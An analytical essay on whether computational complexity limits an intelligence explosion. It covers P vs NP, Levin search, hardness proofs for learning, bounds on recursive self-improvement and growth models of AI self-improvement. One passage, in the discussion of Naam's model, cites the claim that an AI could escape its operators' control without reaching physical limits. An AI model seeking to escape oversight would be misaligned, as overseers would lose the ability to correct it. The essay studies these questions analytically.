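In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson argues that a fast method for solving NP problems would do much more than prove theorems. It could find the smallest circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that outputs a table of past stock prices, the human genome or the works of Shakespeare. People might then study the circuit to predict the market, retrace evolution or generate another play. This assumes that a short description of data usually captures the pattern behind it.

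As a small example, suppose a gardener has tried five trays of seeds:

| Watered | Warm | Lit | Sprouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | No |

Three of the eight possible combinations are missing, and each could have either result, so eight different complete tables fit the data. No single condition or single gate predicts all five results. "Watered and warm", for example, gets the second tray wrong. With two gates chosen from "and", "or" and "not", the only rule that works is that a tray sprouts if it is watered and is also either warm or lit. This rule predicts that a tray with all three will sprout and that the two untested dry combinations won't.

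Whether a circuit with at most two gates fits every row of a table is a question in NP, because a computer can check a proposed circuit by running it on each row. With a fast solver for such questions, a computer could find the smallest number of gates that works by testing zero, then one, then two. It could then work out the circuit through further questions, such as whether a fitting circuit has "or" as its first gate. Exhaustive search soon becomes hopeless, since there are more than 10^2000 ways to wire a circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 gates.

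Small rules that fit many examples tend to predict well because there are few small rules. A rule that is wrong 1 percent of the time has about a 3 × 10^-306 chance (0.99^70,000) of fitting 70,000 random examples. There are 2^1000 rules that take 1,000 bits to write down, so the chance that any rule this bad fits all the examples is below one in 10,000. If a 1,000-bit rule does fit them all, we can therefore be confident that the rule is at least 99 percent accurate on new cases of the same kind.

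The fast method would also help with design. An engineer wants the smallest chip that gives the right output for every possible input, but a chip with 100 input bits has 2^100 possible inputs, too many to test one by one. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes a two-stage solution. The first stage is checking a given chip. One wrong output is enough to prove a chip faulty, so looking for a fault is a problem in NP, and the fast method could do it. The second stage is finding the smallest correct chip. Once any chip can be checked quickly, this is also a problem in NP, so the fast method could solve it too.

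Impagliazzo also imagined a computer that learned English grammar only from examples of correct and incorrect sentences. Neural networks have since learned grammar from examples, although nobody can find the smallest network that can do this. As with proofs, methods without a guarantee have achieved much of what he expected from P = NP.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo explained his five possible worlds through a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. As a boy, Gauss embarrassed his teacher by instantly adding up the numbers from 1 to 100. In the story, the teacher wants revenge and looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer the class can check.

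| World | Can the teacher stump Gauss? | Automatic learning and design |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | No, because Gauss can turn any way of checking an answer into a way of finding it | Routine |
| Heuristica | Only by spending about as long finding the problem as Gauss spends solving it | Mostly routine, but perhaps not for the best designs |
| Pessiland | Yes, but the teacher can't solve it either | No general method for design, but one for learning to imitate an unknown process |
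| Minicrypt | Yes, and the teacher knows the answer | No general method known |
| Cryptomania | Yes, and the teacher can share the answer with another pupil while Gauss listens | No general method known |

*Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, lecture notes by Kabanets and Andrews (2011), sums up Algorithmica, the world where P equals NP, with phrases such as "AI rules" and "No secrets". The two are connected, because a world with secure encryption can't have a machine that efficiently learns every simple pattern. If one-way functions exist, cryptographers can build small circuits whose outputs look random to any efficient method, so no efficient method can learn to predict them. This limit on AI is weak, because there is little reason to think that patterns in grammar or biology resemble encrypted data.

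In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Impagliazzo pointed out that a chain of problems could still become infeasible there. Suppose that solving a problem takes twice as long as finding it did, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes one hour to find and two to solve, the second takes three hours to find and six more to solve. The total time triples with each problem, and after ten it reaches 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years. An intelligence explosion might be such a chain, since each new machine would have to design its successor. In Algorithmica, the time needed to solve a problem wouldn't depend on how long it took to find.

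People assume that they live in Cryptomania whenever a browser sets up a secure connection with a website it has never contacted. Impagliazzo thought this world was the closest to the real one but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best", because every system then considered secure depended on factoring or a related problem. The weakness that AI systems have apparently found in elliptic curves bears out his warning. But even if every public-key system failed, P would not have to equal NP, because the real world could still be Minicrypt.

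### A proof without a usable method

Impagliazzo assumed that if a fast algorithm exists, people know it, and he ignored the question of whether n^100 steps would be feasible. Even if P equalled NP, the algorithm could be unknown or take too many steps to be practical.

Mathematicians have occasionally proved that a fast algorithm exists without being able to write it down. Aaronson's 2017 survey gives examples from the work of Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour on networks. In one, for each number of handles, some algorithm can determine in about n³ steps whether a network of n nodes can be drawn without crossings on a sphere with that many handles. But the algorithm needs a complete list of forbidden patterns, which nobody knows how to find in general and which might be astronomically long. Donald Knuth has speculated that someone will prove P = NP by showing that a fast algorithm exists without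 being able to write it down.

A known method could also be too slow to use. If it took n^100 steps for an input of size n, an input of size 2 would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. The method would need fewer steps than a 2^n search only once n passed about 996, when both would need about 10^300 steps. It would be a galactic algorithm, one that outperforms others only on inputs too large to handle in practice. Encryption would then be "theoretically breakable, though not necessarily broken in practice", as the cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin.

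Aaronson replies that such extreme cases have been rare. Most important problems in P turned out to need only about n, n² or n³ steps, and researchers have often improved on a slow first algorithm. Even an n^1000 algorithm would give them a huge incentive to look for a faster one. This is a good reason to take a proof of P = NP seriously, but the incentive wouldn't guarantee that a faster algorithm exists.

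### Levin's universal search

A known algorithm can be nearly the best possible and still be useless. Leonid Levin published one in 1973, and Computational Complexity's *Universal Search* (2003) explains it using factoring. A computer lists all possible programs and spends half its time running the first, a quarter running the second, an eighth running the third, and so on. Whenever a program outputs a possible factor, the computer tests it by division and stops if it is correct. If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, the search takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program would alone. This multiplier doesn't depend on the size of the number being factored, but it can be large enough to make the search useless.

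Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a version that runs in rounds:

1. The first round has a budget of 2 steps, and each later round has twice the budget of the one before.
2. In a round with budget T, a program that is L bits long may run for T/2^L steps. The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which ensures that together they stay within the budget.
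3. The search ends when a program produces an answer that passes the test.

The rounds up to budget T take fewer than 2T steps in total. A program of L bits that needs t steps finishes when its share of the budget, T/2^L, reaches t, so the whole search takes roughly 2^(L+1) × t steps. For a program of only 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the multiplier 2^(L+1) is about 2 × 10^301.

If P equals NP, Levin's search finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula in polynomial time. Even a proof that named no algorithm would therefore show that people have had a polynomial-time method since 1973, but they would still be unable to use it.

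In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter reduced the multiplier to five by searching for proofs that programs are correct and fast. But his method adds a start-up time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof.

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff proposed a more practical remedy, in which a machine builds new programs from its solutions to earlier problems. Chedid thinks this idea deserves more attention. Picking one solution from a library of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so a program that combines five of them takes about 50 bits. That lowers the multiplier from an absurd size to roughly 2^51, which is still enormous.

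In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin doubts that the multiplier has to be huge. He argues that people must have fairly efficient and general ways of guessing, because they prove difficult theorems with brains that evolved for "jumping in trees". The success of language models at mathematics gives this argument some support. A model that gives the right next step a probability of one in eight has in effect encoded that step in three bits. Training can therefore greatly shorten a search on the kinds of problems people care about, whether or not P equals NP.

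### What a fast solver would still need

A perfect solver for NP would still need someone to specify what counts as an answer. To get a symphony as good as Mozart's, people would first have to write a program that recognizes one. Aaronson suggests that P = NP might help here too, because the solver could fit a neural network to the preferences of hundreds of experts. How well that network would judge new music is an empirical question.

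The solver would also need data. If the gardener used the same soil in all five trays, computing alone could not show what would happen in another soil. Someone would have to plant seeds in that soil and wait. Some well-defined problems outside NP, such as playing perfect chess on an n-by-n board, would also remain hard.

A practical proof of P = NP would most strengthen the second step of the four-step argument for a singularity, that speed makes intractable problems tractable. It would not establish the third step, that designing a smarter machine is one of those problems. The resulting algorithm could help directly with that task only if a program could quickly check that one design is smarter than another. Aaronson therefore concludes that although P = NP "might hasten a robot uprising, it wouldn't guarantee one".

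Aaronson also doesn't seem to think that a singularity has to wait for such a proof. In the November 2026 post where he predicted that a proof of P ≠ NP was near, he wrote that the past week was much as he had always imagined the beginning of an AI singularity. He hoped that it would affect only the part of the world "that involves hard math problems".

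## Is building a smarter machine itself an intractable problem?

The complexity objection matters most at the third step of the argument for a singularity, the claim that faster computers can design a smarter machine. Several researchers have argued that creating intelligence is intractable, or that no machine can make one more capable than itself.

### Training a three-node network

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training a neural network with only three nodes is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. Each node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Two nodes read the inputs, and the third reads the outputs of those two. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right output for every example in a list.

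The proof translates an NP-hard problem that amounts to seating guests at two tables so that no club has all its members at one table. The network gets one input per guest, and the list contains three kinds of examples:

- with no guests present, the output should be 1
- with any single guest present, it should be 0
- with exactly the members of one club present, it should be 1

In the simplest version, the third node outputs 1 only if both of the others do. Each guest alone must then switch off at least one of those two nodes, and that node determines the guest's table. If all the members of a club sat at one table, each alone would push that table's node below its threshold. Together they would push it lower still, so the network would wrongly output 0 for the club. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid seating plan, and any valid plan gives suitable weights.

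The same examples are easy for a bigger network. If the two nodes are replaced with one per guest, each node can use a weight of −1 for its own guest, +1 for everybody else, and a threshold of −1/2. Each node then switches off only when its guest is alone, and no search for weights is needed. The hard problem is fitting the examples with very few nodes, but engineers usually train networks far larger than the minimum. They also accept some errors, and their examples aren't constructed to encode seating puzzles.

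Fitting old examples doesn't guarantee good predictions on new ones, and theorists only partly understand why large networks predict as well as they do. Even so, in June 2026 Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* noted that AI already provides most of the good things people expected from P = NP.

### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim. They said they had proved that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data is intractable, and concluded that any AI system built in the next few decades would be a "decoy" at best.

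They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and the examples come from a probability distribution D. For each situation, some set of behaviors B_s, out of all possible behaviors B, counts as human-like. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, for which

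Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the chance that the program reacts to a random situation in a human-like way. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If 5 out of 100 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 5 percent of the time. With situations of 1,000 bits and d = 2, a program that succeeds 5.0001 percent of the time is good enough. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

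The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives random strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Van Rooij and colleagues take from a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara that finding out which is true is intractable. Anyone who had a fast learning method of the kind Ingenia needs could find out as follows:

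1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviors, and run the learning method on them.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, answer that none exists.

Ingenia's learning method is supposed to find a program that beats chance whenever a perfect program exists, but if no perfect program exists, nothing the method produces can beat chance. The method would therefore quickly solve the intractable problem of telling these two cases apart, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists.

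They call the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since real engineers have messier data. They also apply it to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could feasibly make the pieces and put them together, the whole task would be feasible.

Van Rooij and colleagues also make the narrower, sound point that anyone who calls the creation of human-level AI inevitable needs a method that is sure to succeed in a realistic time. Nobody has such a method, but one without a guarantee may still succeed.

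### What the proof assumes about the data

The trouble is in step 1. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, pointed out that D is introduced as the distribution of human behavior, but the proof allows it to be any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance therefore needn't resemble anything people do, so a method could learn human behavior very well and still fail on those strings without contradiction.

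The proof also implies that some tasks machines can already learn are intractable. Guerzhoy observed that it works equally well for labeling the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks had learned to do that well by 2012. The proof would even make learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones intractable.

The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern some efficient program could produce. Secure encryption already implies this limit, and computer scientists have accepted it since Leslie Valiant's work on learning in 1984. It doesn't follow that human behavior is one of the unlearnable patterns, just as the NP-completeness of SAT doesn't make every formula intractable. Formulas with only two alternatives in each clause, for example, are easy to solve.

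Repairing the proof would take a mathematical description of human behavior, which nobody has. Human behavior is also highly structured. For example, a record of chess moves follows the rules of chess, which excludes most of the distributions the proof allows.

A defender might reply that some human behavior must be unlearnable because people can carry out almost any algorithm, including encryption, with pen and paper. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become easy if the data include the intermediate steps or computer code for the algorithm. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the encrypted message, so failing to predict it is weak evidence about intelligence.

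Any proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. A method can suit the patterns that actually occur even though no method is best for every possible pattern. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design makes them easy to train on natural images.

Children pose a serious difficulty for applying the theorem to real human behavior. Ingenia may use any method, including whatever a child's brain does, and a child who sees a limited sample of human behavior acts like a human being within a few years. Van Rooij and colleagues can consistently hold that thinking is tractable while learning to think is not, but children manage both. They start with brains that evolution has shaped, so it remains an open question how hard it is to find a good enough inductive bias.

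Language models also meet the theorem's low standard on ordinary text, because they predict a writer's next word far more often than chance. No finite record can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but the record is evidence about the forecast that AI will produce only decoys for decades, because that forecast concerns systems of a particular size. The theorem is also about imitation, and a machine can design better learning software without behaving as a person would.

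The reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original proof. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates a range of skeptical arguments in terms of computing theory. Many of them amount to the claim that a computer could produce human-level language efficiently but couldn't learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that even the arguments precise enough to formalize are far from being proved. He also doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behavior is tractable.

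### A program too complex to find

Evolution is the obvious counterexample to the claim that nothing can feasibly produce intelligence. Guerzhoy argues that if a physical process on Earth produced people, and producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. A less drastic explanation is possible, because a problem can be intractable as it grows and still be feasible at the one size evolution had to deal with.

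*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on an internet forum, accepts the unlikely event. It treats creating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an optimization problem, in which every program has an intelligence score and the designer wants a program with a high one. The author conjectures that the work of finding such a program grows exponentially with the program's length.

The post measures difficulty by a quantity closely related to Levin's universal search. The quantity is the smallest sum of length in bits and logarithm of running time among all programs that could produce the intelligent one. A design that needs 1,000 bits of specification is therefore far beyond the reach of such a search.

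Intelligence would have been out of reach for evolution too if evolution had searched blindly. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* mentions an estimate that 10^44 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tested one random 1,000-bit string, the chance that any of them hit a particular string would be about one in 10^257.

The forum post explains evolution's success by observer selection. In an infinite universe, evolution would produce intelligence somewhere even if its chance of doing so on any one planet were tiny. People exist only on planets where it succeeded, so they would find that it had succeeded on theirs however unlikely that was.

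A step that improbable is about equally likely to have happened at any time when it was possible, so it would be a strange coincidence if it came immediately after evolution had prepared everything else for it. To avoid this coincidence, the author divides human intelligence into an "easy" module that natural selection could gradually improve and a "hard" one that appeared by luck in a chimpanzee-like ancestor and replaced a cruder version. The best candidate for earlier preparation is the hand, which by the author's figures evolved about 100 million years ago. Trees will disappear from Earth in about 600 million years, and the author judges that 100 million is not a small enough fraction of that to rule the idea out.

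If this were right, people could copy the hard module from the brain but couldn't design a better one. They could build superhuman machines only by improving the easy module, and the gains from that might be small.

One reader of the post objected that the same arguments would make chess programs and object recognition infeasible. The author answered that those are narrow systems, whereas general intelligence is a "magic wand" that solves every problem you delegate to it. Another reader pointed out that a designer wants any program that is intelligent enough, not the shortest or best one, and thought complexity theory was a bad analogy for reaching a fixed level of intelligence. The author conceded that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general problem is exponential. The author also later called the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified".

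The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that no partial version of the hard module helps much. If each correct bit in a 1,000-bit design brought a small advantage of its own, a designer could find them all in about 1,000 trials by testing one bit at a time. Natural selection keeps partial successes, and so does neural network training, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The post itself supposes that a cruder module did a similar job before the hard one appeared, which makes a sudden leap less necessary.

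Crows and octopuses are evidence against extreme luck as well. Both solve problems well, although their ancestors separated from ours hundreds of millions of years ago. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so observer selection doesn't explain the animals' cleverness. It could still explain the last step, from clever animals to people.

AI has also become much less narrow since the post. A single language model can now prove theorems, write software and discuss medicine, and its developers didn't have to reverse engineer the brain. These models learned mostly from human writing, so they may contain some of what evolution found. Starting from that material shortens the search, which makes the models easier for people to build.

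### What a sealed-off program can gain

Other arguments concern what a machine can add to itself. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Matt Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which programs receive no outside help and have to "figure it out for themselves". He excluded programs that change at random until an external test picks the best, and programs that receive instructions on how to improve.

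Later that year Mahoney supplied a model, which Yampolskiy (2015) summarizes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. A goal is a function that gives every output a score. Roughly, one program improves on another if it has the same goal and can reach a higher score in the same number of steps. A self-improving program prints a better program, which prints a better one, and so on forever. Mahoney proved that such programs can exist, but that the nth program in the sequence has an algorithmic complexity of at most about log n.

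Algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. The bound holds because you can recreate the nth program from just the first program and the number n, by running the first one for n generations. Writing down n takes about log n bits, so the program gains at most about 20 bits of complexity after a million generations and about 30 after a billion. Yampolskiy infers from this that very little knowledge could be gained in practice.

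The mathematics is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of knowledge. In a message that McCabe (2008) quoted in *Is there a model for RSI?*, Peter de Blanc described a machine that copies itself and adds one to a model number in each copy. Only finitely many machines are as simple as the first, so some descendant must be more complex. This refutes the common claim that no machine can produce one more complex than itself, yet the descendants are no cleverer than the first machine. *Complexity and Intelligence* makes the same point with random bits, which add a lot of complexity to a mind but no ability.

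A program's ability can also grow when its complexity hardly does. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within a day it was beating one of the best conventional programs. Its network contained millions of learned numbers, but a short program could recreate them all, apart from any random choices made in training. By Mahoney's measure, AlphaZero's complexity had therefore barely increased.

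The bound does not account for running time. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* argues that a machine can gain from building a successor it could already simulate, because the successor may run much faster than the simulation. It also argues that a program can improve itself by finding a faster program that does the same job.

Yampolskiy offers a proof by contradiction that fails for a similar reason. He supposes that a program can't solve some problem, then rewrites itself into one that can. He counts the rewriting as part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This treats being able to solve a problem eventually, through a successor, as the same as being able to solve it now. *Complexity and Intelligence* compares this kind of reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

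A sealed-off mind does have some limits. It can't deduce which of many possible worlds it lives in, just as the gardener couldn't work out the effect of a different soil without planting seeds. It also can't solve undecidable problems, but *Complexity and Intelligence* argues that observing the outside world wouldn't help with those. Actual AI systems receive data, run experiments and learn from users, so they aren't sealed off and Mahoney's bound doesn't apply to them.

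### Wiedermann's hierarchy

The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann based his argument on undecidable problems. According to Yampolskiy, Wiedermann ranked cognitive systems in an infinite hierarchy of computing power and placed the upper bound of human-level intelligence at a class called Σ2. Exceeding that bound would require information that no computer can calculate, so he concluded that future machines will solve the same problems as people, but "much faster and more reliably".

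Σ2 contains questions of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some checkable condition holds?" One example is whether a program stops on only finitely many inputs. It does if there is some size such that, for every larger input and every length of time, the program is still running after that time. No algorithm answers this question correctly for all programs.

Wiedermann's bound is so high that it excludes very little. Every computer anyone knows how to build falls below it, and nobody has shown that people can solve the undecidable problems at that level. A machine that does a century of research in an afternoon and a machine that can't add could both fall under the bound. His argument rules out "superintelligence" only if the word means solving problems that no algorithm can solve, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine only has to outperform people.

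### Improving a design without perfecting it

All these arguments need a formal definition of "smarter", because a reduction connects precisely defined problems. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a score that averages a program's performance over every computable environment, with more weight on simple ones, but no computer can calculate it exactly. Yampolskiy asks how anyone would compare a program that is better at chess with one that is better at poker, and notes that nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the human level. The lack of a usable measure hampers both the people trying to prove that the machine's designers must fail and the designers themselves, who may not make progress if they can't measure it.

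Yampolskiy also thinks that creating self-improving software is probably NP-complete. He bases this on results by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, including one that dividing thinking time optimally among several problems is NP-complete. But people get a lot done without dividing their thinking time optimally. He also mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general test can determine from an arbitrary program's code whether it is very intelligent. He acknowledges that the theorem doesn't prevent engineers from testing their own designs, and they don't need a more general test.

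In the travelling salesman problem, a bad tour can be improved quickly, even though nobody may ever know the shortest one. If a tour of 1,000 stops on a flat map crosses itself, the salesman can shorten it by removing the two links that cross and reconnecting the ends without a crossing. A computer can check all 499,500 pairs of links for crossings in a moment.

These easy gains run out when no exchange of two links makes the tour shorter. The program then has to consider exchanging three at a time, which means about 166 million combinations, or four, which means about 41 billion. A good solution to a similar problem doesn't guarantee a shortcut either. Yampolskiy cites proofs that finding the best solution to a slightly changed problem can be as hard as starting from scratch.

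AI designers have mostly improved their systems year after year without proving that any design was optimal, much as someone can shorten a bad travelling-salesman tour without finding the shortest one. The gains have been large. A hardness theorem could show that an intelligence explosion is infeasible only if it applied to finding the next worthwhile improvement to an existing system. Nobody has proved such a theorem, and nobody has proved that the next improvement will always be as easy to find as the last.

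## Does self-improvement run away or level off?

A machine that improves itself becomes a better designer each time, but it also uses up the easy improvements first. Progress speeds up if the machine's ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step, and slows down if the difficulty grows faster. Several writers have modeled this with simple equations, and economists have tried to measure which effect is stronger in AI research.

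### Naam's model

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. He imagined an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it. By his reckoning, it could design a successor about 40 percent more intelligent than itself, that successor could design one another 19 percent more intelligent, and all these gains together, however long they continued, would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

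The figures follow if the team has an intelligence of 1 and every designer gets the same amount of time. Building an AI with an intelligence of 2 takes 2², or 4, units of work. In the same time, that AI can do twice as much work as the team, or 8 units, which is enough to build a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.83.

| Designer | Designer's intelligence | Units of work it can do | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
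|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 4 | 2 | 100% |
| First AI | 2 | 8 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 11.3 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 13.5 | 3.67 | 9% |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 14.7 | 3.83 | 4% |

The sequence approaches 4, because a designer at that level can do 16 units of work, just enough to build another like itself.

In Naam's first version, the AI designed a successor "only 70% as intelligent as itself", a figure he probably got by dividing √2 by 2. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that an AI could always do better than 70% by copying itself.

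The corrected model does level off, but the ceiling depends heavily on how steeply difficulty rises with intelligence. If difficulty grows as the cube of intelligence, intelligence levels off at 2.8 times the team's level. With an exponent of 1.5 the ceiling is 8 times the team's level, and with 1.1 it is 2,048 times. Naam allows for a takeoff only if difficulty grows linearly or very close to it, but most people would call a 2,048-fold increase a takeoff.

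The ceiling also disappears if each AI builds on the existing design instead of starting from scratch. Raising intelligence from 2 to 3 then takes 5 units of work (9 minus 4), and raising it from 3 to 4 takes 7 (16 minus 9). The AI works faster in the same proportion, so both steps take equally long, and intelligence rises at a constant rate forever.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* objects mainly to the assumption that resources are fixed. An AI that gains less from each unit of computing can try to get more computing. If every generation in Naam's model had twice the computing power of the one before, intelligence would double every generation without limit. The essay adds that an AI doesn't have to reach the physical limits of intelligence to escape its operators' control. Brains seem to show diminishing returns too, since a cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but isn't obviously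 11 times as clever. Even so, humans, who have 113 times as many neurons as a cat, took over the planet.

The science fiction writer William Hertling agreed with Naam that no AI's intelligence would surge within days, and added that testing improvements takes time. He imagined a first AI that occupies 10,000 computers and wants to try 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea needs 10 hours of training and 2 of testing, one round takes 1.4 years, and the AI is too big to shorten this by running many tests at once. But if hardware gets 100 times cheaper every decade, the same AI needs only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. By then there could be a civilization of such AIs, even if none had become any smarter.

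Twenty years may be an overestimate. If the 13-fold yearly fall in the price of AI performance described earlier continued, then in under four years work that needs 10,000 computers would cost what one computer's work costs now. Hertling's version doesn't depend on a feedback loop, so Naam's argument doesn't apply to it.

### Felten's model and the general equation

Felten based his model for Princeton CITP on the chess record, in which exponential growth in computing produced linear gains in rating. He asked what would happen if designing machines worked the same way, so that a machine's intelligence, I, grew at a rate proportional to log I. After a time T, intelligence would be roughly T log T, or about 6,900 at T = 1,000 and 15,200 at T = 2,000. Doubling the time would therefore multiply intelligence by about 2.2, slightly more than the factor of 2 that linear growth would give.

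Felten found diminishing returns of this kind "very plausible" for machine design but said nobody can know for sure. He concluded that people who predict an explosion have to explain why design would be different.

Both models are close to special cases of the equation dI/dt = I^r, which Moravec used with a feedback exponent r of 1 or more. In this table, I starts at 1, so it initially grows by one unit per unit of time.

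| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 62 |
| 1 | The same | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.5 times | 0.999 |

Moravec found that growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and reaches infinity at a finite date if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential, but it never stops unless something outside the equation imposes a ceiling. Felten's model behaves as if r were just above 0, because log I eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of I. Naam's squared difficulty gives r = 0 if the work carries over from one design to the next.

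More generally, if the total work needed to reach intelligence I grows as I^d, then r = 2 − d. The dividing line is therefore d = 1, where doubling the intelligence doubles the total work needed.

Walsh's complaint that intelligence lacks a scale applies to exponential growth, because a different scale can make the same growth linear. For example, exponential growth in a chess player's odds of beating a fixed opponent is linear growth in Elo rating. But a quantity that reaches infinity at a finite date does so on every scale that has no upper limit, so whether growth is explosive in that sense does not depend on which of those scales is used.

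### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed in 2010 that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The forum post *Why AI may not foom* expresses this "proportionality thesis" as the equation for compound interest, which is the case r = 1. Growth is then exponential, but the thesis doesn't specify the growth rate.

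The post's estimate of the rate assumes that after 80 years of AI research, somebody builds an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined. Each year the AI adds one year's worth of progress to a stock of 80, a return of 1.25 percent, so doubling takes more than fifty years. This result comes from measuring progress in calendar years. One common estimate is that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. An AI that matched the whole field and kept up that pace would double its efficiency in under eight months.

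Chalmers supported the thesis by arguing that the fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replied that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available. He also argued that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to do what he did. Both replies seem right. Chalmers himself called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his thesis.

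Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes the size of the returns on self-improvement its central question. It compares an AI that reinvests its gains in its own design to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

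Yudkowsky's case for k below 1 resembles Felten's. Suppose an investment of w units of thinking returns only ln w further units. With w = 1,000, the return is 6.908. Adding that to the investment raises the return to 6.915, and after that it hardly changes. His case for k far above 1 relies on evolution, which didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". *Why AI may not foom* replies that evolution could enlarge the brain and pack its neurons more tightly, while a sealed-off program can change only its software.

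The reactor also shows that whether a process grows and how fast it grows are separate questions. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late and the reaction depended on them. Without the delay, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. AI research has delays too. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback through better software, better chip designs and building more chips. A better program can be in use within days or weeks, but a chip factory takes years to build, so most of the recent debate concerns an explosion in software alone.

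### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad accepts that machines may reach human-level intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. Two of his arguments, that hardware has physical limits and that exponential growth in computing brings only linear gains, rest on the kinds of evidence discussed earlier for faster hardware.

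Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish to catch go first. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law from 1971 to 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines wouldn't help much, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in the people working on it.

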